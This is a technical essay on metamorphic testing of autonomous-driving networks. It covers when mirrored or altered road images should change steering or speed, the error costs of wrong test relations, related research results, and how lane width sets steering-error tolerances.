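A driver at 15 m/s who sees the obstacle early will start sooner and take the longer path, which feels as gentle as the slower manoeuvre. The steering angle falls by almost half, so the test reports a fault. If the car instead makes the worse manoeuvre and swerves round the obstacle in the same 30 metres, with more than twice the sideways force, the angle changes by 0.8° and the car passes.

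Speed can also determine whether the car should steer. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead on a dry road, a car doing 10 m/s can stop in 17 metres and stay in its lane. At 15 m/s it needs 31 metres, so braking alone isn't quite enough.

Another relation in the same group requires the steering to stay the same when the obstacle changes size, and it has a similar flaw. If a smaller obstacle means the car moves 2 metres sideways instead of 3, the steering angle at 10 m/s over 30 metres falls from 4.0° to 2.7°, a larger change than the test allows.

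The speed relation holds when something else fixes the path, such as a single gap between parked cars, and the speed changes only slightly. Going from 10 to 11 m/s on the same 30-metre path changes the steering angle by about 0.13°. A usable version of the relation would include both conditions. For larger changes in speed, the tester could check the clearance from the obstacle and limit sideways acceleration, without constraining the steering angle.

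## When does a mirrored road call for mirrored steering?

A mirrored road calls for exactly opposite steering when the correct angle depends only on the shape of the lane and the car's position in it. The original angle then determines the new one, so the tester doesn't have to choose a minimum or maximum change. This relation fails when correct driving depends on a side-specific rule, such as keeping to the right, because the rule stays the same when the image is mirrored.

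### Where the change of sign comes from

Let f(x) be the steering angle for image x, with left positive, and let mx be the same image mirrored left to right. The relation is

f(mx) = −f(x)

It has the same form as the sine relation sin(−x) = −sin(x) that Zhang and colleagues used as an example.

The relation is exact under three conditions, one each for the camera, the car and the task. The camera must sit on the car's centreline and point straight ahead. A point X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres in front of it appears in column c + F·X/Z of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels and c is the column for straight ahead. If c is the middle column, mirroring the image is equivalent to replacing X with −X for every point in the scene, so the mirrored image is exactly what the camera would record on a mirror-image road.

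The car must be symmetric, so that its path when the wheels turn 4° to the right mirrors its path when they turn 4° to the left. A car that pulls to one side breaks this condition, and so does a steering sensor that reads 1° when the wheels are straight.

A mirrored road calls for mirrored steering only if the task depends on lane geometry alone. If the aim is to follow the middle of the lane, the best path on the mirrored road is the mirror image of the best path on the original, and a symmetric car follows it with the opposite steering angle.

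Real cars meet the first two conditions only roughly. Suppose the camera sits 10 cm to the left of the centreline. In the mirrored image, the car then appears to be 20 cm further right than the relation implies. Correcting this over the next 20 metres requires an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres. To follow it, a slow car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres needs its front wheels turned by about 0.16°. A camera that points 1° to one side has a larger effect. The mirrored road looks 2° out of line, which amounts to 0.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres. The correction is then 0.56° at the front wheels, or 8.4° at the steering wheel with a steering ratio of 15 to 1. A tester should check how the camera is mounted before attributing an error to the network.

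### The odd and even parts

Mathematicians call a function odd if it changes sign under mirroring and even if it stays the same. Any steering function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

o(x) = (f(x) − f(mx))/2

e(x) = (f(x) + f(mx))/2

The relation requires f(x) + f(mx) to be zero. That sum is 2e(x), so a network breaks the relation by twice its even part.

Suppose a network outputs +6° on a left bend and −4° on the mirrored copy. The odd part is 5°, the even part is 1° and the violation is 2°. Here are the same sums for that bend and three other invented scenes:

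| Scene | f(x) | f(mx) | Odd part | Even part | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | +6° | −4° | +5° | +1° | 2° |
| Straight road | +1° | +1° | 0° | +1° | 2° |
| Right bend | −3° | +5° | −4° | +1° | 2° |
| Van parked on the right | +4° | +2° | +1° | +3° | 6° |

The even part is 1° in the first three rows, so the network behaves like a symmetric function with 1° of left steering added. This bias cancels in a fog test, which subtracts one output from the other, but doubles in the mirror test, which adds them. A 1° bias would therefore exceed a tolerance of 1.5° on every image in the recording, and the tester might report thousands of faults with one cause.

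The van is a separate problem because the network steers left whichever side the van is on, and so steers towards the van in the mirrored image. Subtracting the 1° bias from every output would remove the first three violations and leave a 4° violation for the van. It is therefore worth calculating the average even part over the whole recording before counting violations, and reporting it separately from the remaining deviations.

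The bias may not be a fault. If the recording car's steering sensor read 1° with the wheels straight, 1° is the right output for that car on a straight road, and the symmetric-car condition does not hold.

The test cannot detect errors in the odd part. A network passes if it steers twice as far as it should in both directions, or if it steers the wrong way on every bend. If the correct angles are +5° and −5°, outputs of −5° and +5° also add up to zero.

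### Rules that name a side

Consider an American two-way road with one lane in each direction. The car is in the middle of the right-hand lane, the road is straight, and the correct angle is zero. The mirrored photograph puts the car in the left-hand lane, and the relation still asks for zero. An American driver who found herself there would move back to the right. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane over 60 metres at 15 m/s takes up to 1.4° at the front wheels, by the formula that gave the obstacle-avoidance angles. (If the correct angles for the two images don't cancel, a network that satisfies the relation must be wrong on at least one of them by half the difference or more.)

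Oncoming traffic changes how the car should steer. If the original photograph shows an oncoming car on the left, the mirrored copy shows it on the right, as in a normal scene from Britain or Australia, where traffic keeps left. Moving right would mean driving towards that car, so the sensible response is to stay in the lane. Whether a network built only for American roads should recognise this depends on its operational design domain.

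Position within a lane raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the drivers in the training data kept 20 cm to the right of the middle. If they did so to stay clear of oncoming traffic, the preference mirrors with the scene and the relation still holds. But if the network has only learned to keep 20 cm to the right, the mirrored image places the car 20 cm to the left, and the network steers to move it 40 cm to the right. Making that move over 20 metres takes a front-wheel angle of 0.32°.

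Overtaking and turning rules can require much larger differences. German drivers keep to the right on a motorway and overtake on the left, so a car cruising correctly in the right-hand lane appears to be blocking the overtaking lane when the image is mirrored. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping. In the mirrored image, this becomes a left turn on red, which is usually illegal.

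Arrows on signs cause less trouble than text, because a mirrored sign warning of a left bend becomes a sign warning of a right bend, which is what the mirrored road has. In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) mirrored the inputs of a program that predicts where pedestrians will walk from overhead drone pictures. They noticed that the word "Slow" painted on a road would become unreadable, so instead of the photograph they mirrored a segmentation map, which marks the type of area at each point and contains no lettering. That works for a program that takes such a map as its input, as theirs does, but a network that steers directly from camera images has no intermediate map to mirror. Text on a road usually affects how fast to drive more than how far to turn the wheel, so the problem should matter less in steering tests.

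### Mirroring the rule as well

The repair is to make the rule an input and mirror it too:

f(mx, mr) = −f(x, r)

Here r stands for everything in the driving task that specifies a side, and mr is r with left and right exchanged. "Keep right" becomes "keep left", and a route instruction to turn left at the next junction becomes one to turn right. On the American two-way road, the mirrored car should stay where it is under the mirrored rule, so the correct steering angle is zero in both images.

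Mirroring the traffic rules of a country that drives on the right doesn't always produce the rules of a country that drives on the left. Germans drive on the right and Australians on the left, but at an unmarked crossroads both must give way to vehicles coming from the right. The mirrored German rule would give priority to vehicles from the left, which is not the rule in either country. A tester who replaces mr with "Australian law" will therefore have the correct rule for lane keeping but the wrong priority rule at some junctions.

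Most steering networks in this literature do not take r as an input. A company that has trained one version for each side of the road can still test the relation by checking that the left-hand version's output on mx is the opposite of the right-hand version's output on x. This comparison is looser, because the two versions were trained on different recordings and will differ for reasons unrelated to mirroring.

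With only one network, the tester has to stick to scenes in which r makes no difference. A workable version is:

- **Given** a road with a single lane, both of its edges visible, no junction, no other vehicles, and no sign or marking that affects the steering,
- **when** the tester mirrors the image,
- **then** the steering angle must change sign, to within a tolerance that covers the camera's mounting and the usual position in the lane.

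Slip roads, narrow country lanes and single lanes between roadwork barriers call for mirrored steering when the image is mirrored. One carriageway of a motorway doesn't, even though all its traffic goes the same way, because the rule about which lane to use still depends on which side of the road the country drives on. When a scene is hard to classify, the tester can ask whether the correct steering would be the same if the country switched sides.

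Even a single lane isn't always symmetric. On American one-way roads the left edge line is yellow and the right one is white, so mirroring the image swaps the colours. A network that relies on the colours may steer less reliably in a mirrored scene that a human driver would find easy. I would still count a swerve as a fault, since worn paint and temporary markings can put unfamiliar colours on real roads.

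### Can a network tell that a photograph is mirrored?

Engineers also mirror images to get more training data, normally with the steering angles negated to match. This relies on the correct angle changing sign, as the test does, but it also relies on mirrored scenes being about as common as the originals. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, write this second assumption as

D(x) = D(mx)

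where D(x) is how likely an image is to occur. To find out how badly ordinary photographs break it, they trained networks to tell originals from mirrored copies. Guessing would be right half the time. The training photographs were all pictures of people from Instagram, and a second test set from Flickr covered a broader range, including landscapes and close-ups.

| Training photographs | Preparation | Correct on Instagram | Correct on Flickr |
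|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Resized | 92% | 57% |
| Instagram | Cropped at random | 80% | 59% |
| Instagram without text | Cropped at random | 74% | 55% |

Text was a very strong cue. Without it, the networks relied on details such as watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and the side shirts button on. Part of the 92% came from traces that people can't see, left by JPEG compression and the step that reconstructs colours from a camera's sensor. Random cropping removes the most obvious traces, but Lin and colleagues show that compression and colour reconstruction together leave a directional mark even in cropped images.

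None of these are driving photographs, so the percentages don't apply to road scenes. Mirrored road scenes may well be easier to spot, since any oncoming car shows which side of the road traffic uses.

The steering relation can still hold when an image is recognisably mirrored, since somebody who notices a back-to-front shop sign still knows which way the road bends. But a network may violate the relation because it responded to lettering or compression marks that no real road would produce. A tester can check by finding real photographs of right-hand bends as sharp as the mirrored left-hand ones. If the network steers well on the real bends and badly on the mirrored ones, the mirroring is probably the cause.

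Because of the same asymmetry, training on flipped images may show the network roads it will never drive on. This can waste some effort, but the network can learn the correct steering angle for both original and flipped scenes if it can distinguish them.

### Flipped training images in Australia

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare networks trained on American roads for Australian motorways. They trained PilotNet, a steering network from NVIDIA, on American images, either as recorded or flipped. They then tested each version on Australian roads, with and without further training on 30,000 local frames, and repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network. The errors below are mean squared errors in steering angle. The slope is that of a straight line fitted to the predicted angles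 against the true ones, and would be 1 for a perfect network.

| Training | PilotNet error | PilotNet slope | ResNet error | ResNet slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | −0.18 | 359.57 | 0.12 |
| Flipped American | 930.03 | −0.47 | 824.27 | −0.55 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 0.22 | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| Flipped American, then Australian | 3.51 | 0.44 | 3.88 | 0.55 |

An error of 930.03 means the steering was typically off by 30°. Mehraban and colleagues blame mirrored signs, text and the car's position relative to the lanes. Text seems an unlikely cause, because they shrink each image to 200 by 66 pixels, which would leave few signs legible.

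A simpler possibility is that nobody negated the steering angles. The article mentions flipping the images horizontally but not changing the labels. A network trained that way would learn to steer right on left-hand bends, so its slope on real roads would be negative, as it is for both flipped networks.

The slopes can't settle the question, though, because PilotNet has a negative slope even without flipping. The error is also too large for a pure sign mistake. The best network's slope is 0.44, so it undershoots the true angles by 56% on average, yet its typical error is only 1.9°. If both figures come from the same frames, the true angles can't typically be larger than about 3.5°. A network that output the exact opposite of every true angle would then be off by about 7° at most, a squared error of 49. Missing minus signs could therefore explain the negative slopes, but not most of the squared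 error of 930.

By the same arithmetic, a network that always steered straight ahead would have scored about 12 or less. Before local training, both American-trained versions of PilotNet scored far worse, at 343.59 and 930.03, so comparing those scores means comparing two networks that couldn't steer on these roads at all.

The comparison bears indirectly on the mirror relation. Mirroring every training image and negating every angle should produce a mirror-image network, apart from chance differences between training runs. Its output on x is −f(mx), where f is the ordinary network and mx is the mirrored image. If f were odd, that would equal f(x), and the two networks would make the same errors. Without the negated angles, the flipped network would output f(mx), and an odd f would make its typical error at most 7° larger than the ordinary network's 18.5°. The flipped network's actual error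 is 30.5°, so the American PilotNet was probably far from odd on Australian images, whether or not the angles were negated. This result comes from a network well outside the conditions it had learned, and it doesn't show that correct steering fails to change sign.

Local training after flipping gave the lowest error of the four, 3.51 compared with 4.17 without flipping. This is a reason to consider flipped images as a starting point for training, but it is not evidence for the test relation, because training on local frames had corrected whatever the model learned wrongly from the flipped ones.

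Testers can make the same labelling mistake. Someone who mirrors the image but forgets the minus sign is checking whether f(mx) = f(x), and a good network fails that check on every bend. If missing minus signs did reverse the flipped networks' steering, those networks would still pass a correctly written mirror test, because f(x) + f(mx) is still zero when a network steers the wrong way on both images. To catch the reversal, the tester needs at least a few images for which the correct direction is known.

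### Mirrored maps of Boston and Singapore

Mirrored maps avoid the problems with lettering and compression. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies that receive the positions of lanes and vehicles instead of camera images. They trained one policy on human driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and another on human driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. They then tested each policy in the other city, both with the original map and with the map mirrored to match the side the policy had learned.

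| Policy | Test map | Reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Singapore | 42.25% | 0.6795 |
| Boston | Singapore, mirrored | 43.96% | 0.6756 |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.67% | 0.6585 |
| Singapore | Boston, mirrored | 38.20% | 0.6278 |

The realism score measures how closely the simulated driving resembles recorded human driving. For comparison, the Singapore policy reached its goal 55.49% of the time in Singapore, and the Boston policy 55.77% of the time in Boston. Mirroring therefore closed about 13% of the gap in Singapore and 8% in Boston. With 800 test scenarios per city, gains of this size could be due to chance.

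Traffic side causes some failures. In one Boston scene, a vehicle driven by the Singapore policy drifts into the oncoming lane and crashes head-on after 3.6 seconds. But only 3.9% of the Boston policy's runs in Singapore involved a collision, while 36% involved leaving the road. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to other differences between the cities, such as junction layouts, lane widths and traffic density.

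The experiment tested whether mirroring could replace further training, and it couldn't. It is also a rough closed-loop mirror test, because the policy controls every moving vehicle. If the policy were exactly odd, each run on the mirrored map would be the mirror image of the original run. The policy would reach the goal equally often on both maps, and its realism would be the same provided the testers mirrored the human recordings used for comparison.

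By that measure, success rates that differ by 1.7 and 1.5 points are close to what an odd policy would produce. But the totals could hide many changes if mirroring turned some failures into successes and almost as many successes into failures. The drop of 0.03 in the Singapore policy's realism suggests that its driving did change. A proper test would pair each run with its mirrored version and count how many changed from success to failure or back. It would also include each policy's home city, where unfamiliar roads are a less likely cause of failure.

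### Left-hand driving without left-hand training

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a driving simulator and training method from Applied Intuition, trained policies by having them drive among copies of themselves, with no human examples. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism on Singapore's maps, against 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. A policy trained on Waymo's maps, which also have right-hand traffic, scored 0.753.

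Each average covers about 100 scenarios, so the order of the three means little. But a policy that always kept right should have done much worse, and Wu and colleagues conclude that theirs follows the local lanes instead.

The test was fairly easy on this point. Each vehicle started from a recorded position, so it was already on the left, and the simulation ran for eight seconds. A policy that only stayed in its lane would look competent for most of that time. Turning across a junction into the correct side of another road is a better check, but the average score doesn't separate those turns from lane keeping.

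The simulator encodes the traffic side in the lane geometry, so mirroring the map also mirrors the traffic rule. The policy therefore receives the rule r as part of its input, as the repaired relation requires. A policy that satisfies f(mx, mr) = −f(x, r) should drive well in Singapore, but good driving there doesn't prove that the policy satisfies the relation. Nobody ran the same scene in both versions and compared the steering, and a policy could drive well on both sides of the road while steering slightly differently on each.

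Wu and colleagues list the lack of camera input as a limitation, and it restricts what their result implies for tests on photographs. A camera network has to infer each lane's direction from paint, signs and other vehicles. An image of an empty two-way road with a plain white centre line may not show which side is correct, so the tester should leave it out of the mirror test.

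## What does a wrong requirement cost?

A network that fully satisfies a false requirement must make errors. Strict invariance, for example, requires the same output for the original and transformed inputs, so if the correct outputs differ, the network is wrong on at least one input by at least half that difference. A wider tolerance band lowers this minimum error, but a band wide enough to reduce it to zero also accepts serious faults.

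### The smallest possible error

Let a be the correct output for the source input and b the correct output for the follow-up. Under strict invariance, the network gives the same output, c, for both. Its errors, |c − a| and |c − b|, add up to at least |a − b|, so the larger error is at least |a − b|/2 whatever c is. The midpoint, c = (a + b)/2, minimizes the larger error by making both errors exactly |a − b|/2.

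Suppose the correct speed is 25 m/s on a dry road and 18 m/s in heavy rain, when the car takes longer to stop. The best single speed for both conditions is 21.5 m/s, which is 3.5 m/s too slow in the dry and 3.5 m/s too fast in the wet. With a one-second reaction time and the cautious wet braking rate of 2.7 m/s² from the earlier example, a car doing 21.5 m/s needs about 107 metres to stop in the rain, compared with 78 metres at 18 m/s.

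A mirror relation requires a network that outputs the steering angle c on an image to output −c on its mirror image. If the correct angles for the two images are a and b, the errors are |c − a| and |c + b|. These add up to at least |a + b|, so the larger is at least |a + b|/2. On the American two-way road in the previous section, the correct angle was zero in the original photograph and up to 1.4° to the right in the mirrored one. With left positive and the largest value taken, a = 0 and b = −1.4°, so a network that satisfies the relation is off by at least 0.7° on one of the images. If the error is split evenly, the network steers 0.7° to the left on the original photograph, towards the oncoming lane.

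### What a tolerance band changes

With a tolerance band the two outputs can differ. Call them p and q, with |p − q| ≤ ε. Then

|a − b| ≤ |a − p| + |p − q| + |q − b|

The middle term is at most ε, so the two errors add up to at least |a − b| − ε, and the larger is at least

(|a − b| − ε)/2

If ε exceeds |a − b|, the relation forces no error at all. For a mirror relation, |a + b| replaces |a − b|. Here are the results for 25 m/s dry and 18 m/s wet, with the speeds the test accepts in the rain from a network that drives correctly in the dry:

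| ε | Smallest possible value of the larger error | Speeds accepted in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 25 m/s only |
| 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 23 to 27 m/s |
| 4 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 21 to 29 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 0 | 18 to 32 m/s |

At ε = 7, a network that drives correctly can pass, but so can one that ignores the rain or one that speeds up in the rain, to 32 m/s. A network that drives at 18 m/s in the dry and 25 m/s in the wet also passes, although it has the two speeds reversed. If the tester uses the same band for a change that should make no difference, such as a slightly greyer sky, the test accepts a change in speed of 25 km/h. A directional relation with a minimum and a maximum drop in speed would accept the correct behaviour without accepting these errors.

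The midpoint minimises the larger of the two errors, but training usually minimises the mean squared error, which gives more weight to common scenes. If nine scenes in ten are dry, the single speed with the lowest mean squared error is 24.3 m/s, which is only 0.7 m/s too slow in the dry but 6.3 m/s too fast in the rain. As the share of wet scenes falls from half to a tenth, the mean squared error drops from 12.25 to 4.4, even though the network's error in the rain grows.

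### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic

Some networks satisfy a relation exactly because their designers built it into the structure. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguish three ways in which such a built-in relation can fit the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, apply the same distinction to each input separately, so that one task can contain all three. Let f(x) be the correct output for input x, p(x) how likely x is to occur, and g the change, which acts on inputs and outputs:

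- The relation is correct at x if the changed input can occur and the required output is right for it: p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) = g f(x).
- It is incorrect at x if the changed input can occur but the required output is wrong for it: p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) ≠ g f(x).
- It is extrinsic at x if the changed input never occurs: p(gx) = 0.

A metamorphic relation might require a network to give the same label when a digit is turned upside down. This relation is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes 9, and extrinsic for 4, which becomes something that isn't a digit.

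The 2023 theory also gives lower bounds on the error. For an invariance relation, the network gives the same output for all inputs that the change turns into one another, so its mean squared error on them can't be lower than the variance of their correct outputs. For an equivariance relation such as mirroring, the bound is the variance after undoing the change on each correct output. With two equally likely inputs, the bounds are (a − b)²/4 and (a + b)²/4, the squares of the errors above. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends these bounds to calibration, which is how well a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

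Wang and colleagues tested the corresponding bound for classification on printed digits. They compared an ordinary network with one that had to give the same label when a digit was rotated by a quarter turn or flipped. An upside-down 9 looks like a 6, so the constrained network can't tell the two digits apart, and its accuracy is theoretically at most 50% on them and 90% overall.

| Network | All digits | 6 | 9 |
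|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Constrained | 92.5% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Theoretical limit if constrained | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The constrained network did better than its supposed bound, probably because a rotated 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts. Where the shapes differ, the relation is extrinsic and forces no error. The accuracy of the bound therefore depends on how well the tester knows which inputs occur, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

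Another of their experiments is closer to driving, because its task has a rule that names a side. A robot had to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right, using a network that had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored. If the network pushes the cube left in one scene, it must push it right in the mirrored scene, so it can succeed at most half the time. When they mixed in a stacking task that mirroring doesn't affect, the limit rose to 0.5 + 0.5c, where c is the share of stacking. Measured success rates were close to that limit.

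### Fog, a two-way road and a sign

Whether a driving relation is correct, incorrect or extrinsic depends on the output and on the operational design domain. In this table, the starting speed in the fog example is too high for the distance the driver can see:

| Change | Requirement | Domain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog added, lane still visible | same steering at the recorded speed | includes fog | correct |
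| Fog added, lane still visible | same speed | includes fog | incorrect |
| Empty two-way road mirrored | opposite steering | United States | incorrect |
| Two-way road with an oncoming car mirrored | opposite steering | United States | extrinsic |
| Two-way road with an oncoming car mirrored | opposite steering | United States and Britain | correct |
| 50 sign mirrored | same speed | anywhere | extrinsic |

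An American car can be in the left-hand lane of an empty road, for example after overtaking, but it almost never meets normal traffic that keeps left. If the maker also sells the car in Britain, such traffic is ordinary and the relation is correct.

No country uses speed signs with mirrored digits. A driver who saw one might read it as 50 or slow down out of caution, and no traffic rule settles which is right. Wang and colleagues, in the 2022 work, treat the correct output for such inputs as undefined, so neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about how well the network chooses its speed. The correct steering past the sign is still well defined, because the road keeps its shape. A mirrored "keep left" arrow, however, is a real "keep right" sign, so it is incorrect to require a sign reader to give both the same label.

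Strictly speaking, almost every edited photograph is extrinsic, because no camera will ever record exactly those pixels. The classification helps in testing only if the tester asks whether a similar scene could occur, which is a matter of judgement.

An extrinsic relation forces no error on real inputs, but building it into a network can still help or harm. In the 2022 experiments, networks had to estimate how far three toy ducks had been turned between two pictures. A built-in rotation symmetry improved accuracy when it was extrinsic, especially with few training examples. When it was incorrect, accuracy could not exceed 62.5%, and the ordinary network did better. An extrinsic symmetry did harm in a later version of the robot's sorting task, where Wang and colleagues gave the two sides of the workspace different shades of grey so that a mirrored scene never occurred. The constrained network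 succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%, because the constrained network had to learn to tell left from right by the shades. On an American one-way road with several lanes, a network with mirroring built in would similarly have to keep right by staying away from the yellow edge line.

Later research suggests that the damage from an incorrect symmetry is sometimes contained. In the regression experiments of *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025), errors grew gradually as the symmetry became more wrong, and stayed mostly where it failed. But *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) reports that in systems that learn by trial and error, errors spread from the places where the symmetry failed to nearby positions and led to poor moves. This makes sense because the value of a position depends on where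 the system can go next. The spread of errors is a reason to worry about driving policies trained in a closed loop.

### Networks that ignore what matters

A network can also satisfy a false invariance that nobody required. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied changes to an image that alter the right answer but not the network's. They built an image classifier that could be run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They kept the values that determined the class of one image, replaced the rest with values from a second image, and ran the classifier backwards on the combination. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

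In a simpler experiment, they added a single pixel to handwritten digits whose position gave away the answer. A standard network made no errors in training, but 73.8% of its answers were wrong once the pixel was gone. It had learned to ignore the digit. When background textures gave away the answer instead, the error rate after the textures were shuffled was 87.8%, barely better than guessing. Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the training objective to discourage the network from discarding information about the class. On their own network, this cut the error rates from 57.1% to 34.7% and from 73.7% to 60.0%. (The larger improvements they report compare it with a different network.)

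Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training a network to be more stable can worsen this problem. Many defences train a classifier to give the same answer when an attacker changes each pixel by up to some limit. If the limit is large enough for the attacker to turn a 3 into a 5, the original answer becomes wrong.

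Researchers generated 100 altered digits automatically for each type of limit and made another 50 by hand, then had 40 people label a mix of altered and ordinary digits. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that it classified at least 87% of the standard test images correctly under any change within that limit. The proof was sound, but it relied on the assumption that no such change alters the correct label. On the automatic alterations, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the handmade alterations, it agreed with them on 12%. A network that never changed its answer would get about the same scores.

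Undefended networks did better on the altered digits. When automatic alterations within the 0.4 limit changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, and one of the defended networks agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from only a few dozen images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and agreement with people fell as the training limit rose. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

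The false requirement didn't hurt accuracy on the standard test because it contains few digits halfway between a 3 and a 5. The requirement is extrinsic when judged by that data set, but incorrect when judged by what people can read. A false requirement could likewise leave a speed network's test accuracy unchanged if all the test recordings came from dry roads.

Later papers differ on how hard the trade-off is to avoid. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, report preliminary results in which a different training method improved both kinds of robustness. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both when training uses both kinds of altered image at once rather than one after the other. It also finds that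 an earlier algorithm for making such images mislabeled some of them, so people had to do the labeling. But Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used an image generator to make small changes that altered an image's true class, and found that robust networks still did very poorly on the changed images.

Something similar happens in driving. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clear images and 59.5% with completely black ones. It could apparently guess the answers from the wording of the questions, which named the camera and the object's position. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" under every type of image damage. Both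 models would do very well on a fog test that only compared their answers with and without fog. Not every model behaved like this, and the larger Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without images. People scored 93.3% on clear images and much lower on damaged ones, as expected if they relied on the images.

These models are now old. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen and Mammen, 2026) tested five newer ones and found that the effect of damaged images varied with the model, the questions and the number of views.

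The obvious safeguard is to test for required changes as well as stability. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for planners, which choose a car's path, by removing objects that shouldn't matter and altering ones that should. On four simulated planners, a filter that hid 67% of all objects scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for stability. Two other filters also made the plans more stable, and would have counted as improvements if stability were the only score. But with them, the share of cases in which the planner reacted in the right direction to a real hazard fell from 63–69% to 10–27%.

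### A test can be withdrawn

If the tester wrongly requires equal speeds on dry and wet roads, a network that correctly drives at 25 m/s in the dry and 18 m/s in the wet fails at any tolerance ε below 7 m/s. This failure is a false alarm, which the tester can fix by correcting the relation. The test doesn't change the network, so the requirement causes a driving error only if somebody acts on the alarm and adjusts the network until it passes.

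Retraining is the most likely way for this to happen. If a developer retrained a speed network on rainy images with their dry-road labels, as Tian and colleagues did for steering, it would learn to drive at 25 m/s in the rain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training in which an image keeps its label however much snow the developer adds, and notes the assumption that such changes preserve the label. That assumption is fine when the task is to name a parked van, but wrong when the task is to choose a speed. In the duck experiment, adding rotated copies to the training data also hurt an ordinary network when the symmetry was incorrect.

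Building the relation into the network goes further, because the network then satisfies it on every input. For mirroring, this only requires running any network f on the image x and its mirrored copy mx, and outputting the odd part, (f(x) − f(mx))/2. Suppose f is perfect on the American two-way road and outputs 0° on the original and 1.4° to the right on the mirrored copy. The combined network steers 0.7° to the left on the original, so it is faulty even though f was perfect, and it still passes the mirror test with no deviation.

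Averaging outputs in this way can be risky even when the requirement is true. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) shows that when the inputs to a simple linear model aren't symmetric, symmetrising the finished model can give much larger errors than leaving it alone. Training on transformed copies always helped in the same setting.

A mirror test is also useless for a network with mirroring built in, because the network can't fail it. To check whether the network steers correctly, the tester needs images with known steering angles, including some where left and right are not interchangeable.

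## How much steering error can a car safely absorb?

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car with half a metre to spare in its lane can absorb a constant error of about a quarter of a degree at the front wheels for one second. At 10 m/s, it can absorb 1.6° for the same time. These limits are based on the lane and the car, so they are tied to safety, unlike DeepTest's multiple and DeepRoad's fixed bounds. They fall so steeply with speed that no single limit in degrees suits both a town street and a motorway.

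### From lane width to degrees

A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres of clearance on each side. If the car normally wanders up to 0.3 metres from the centre, 0.5 metres is left to absorb steering errors.

Now suppose the front wheels are off by a constant angle δ, in radians. With a wheelbase of L, the car's heading after t seconds is wrong by

ψ = vδt/L

and the car drifts sideways at a speed of vψ. Adding up the drift over t seconds gives the sideways movement:

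y = v²δt²/(2L)

Solving for the steering error gives the tolerance band:

δ = 2yL/(v²t²)

This assumes small angles and tyres that don't slip sideways. For half a metre and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the bands at the front wheels are:

| Speed | Error lasts 0.5 s | Error lasts 1 s | Error lasts 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.4° | 1.6° | 0.40° |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 2.9° | 0.71° | 0.18° |
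| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 1.0° | 0.26° | 0.06° |
| 35 m/s (126 km/h) | 0.52° | 0.13° | 0.03° |

With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the one-second values at 10 and 25 m/s are about 24° and 3.9° at the steering wheel.

Doubling either the speed or the duration of the error divides the band by four. A tolerance in degrees is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states how long the error may last. Glare from a puddle might cause steering errors for a few frames, while fog can cause them for minutes.

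The formula applies to an error that always points the same way. Errors of the same typical size that are unrelated from one image to the next partly cancel, so at 20 images a second they move the car only about a quarter as far in one second.

### The heading error stays behind

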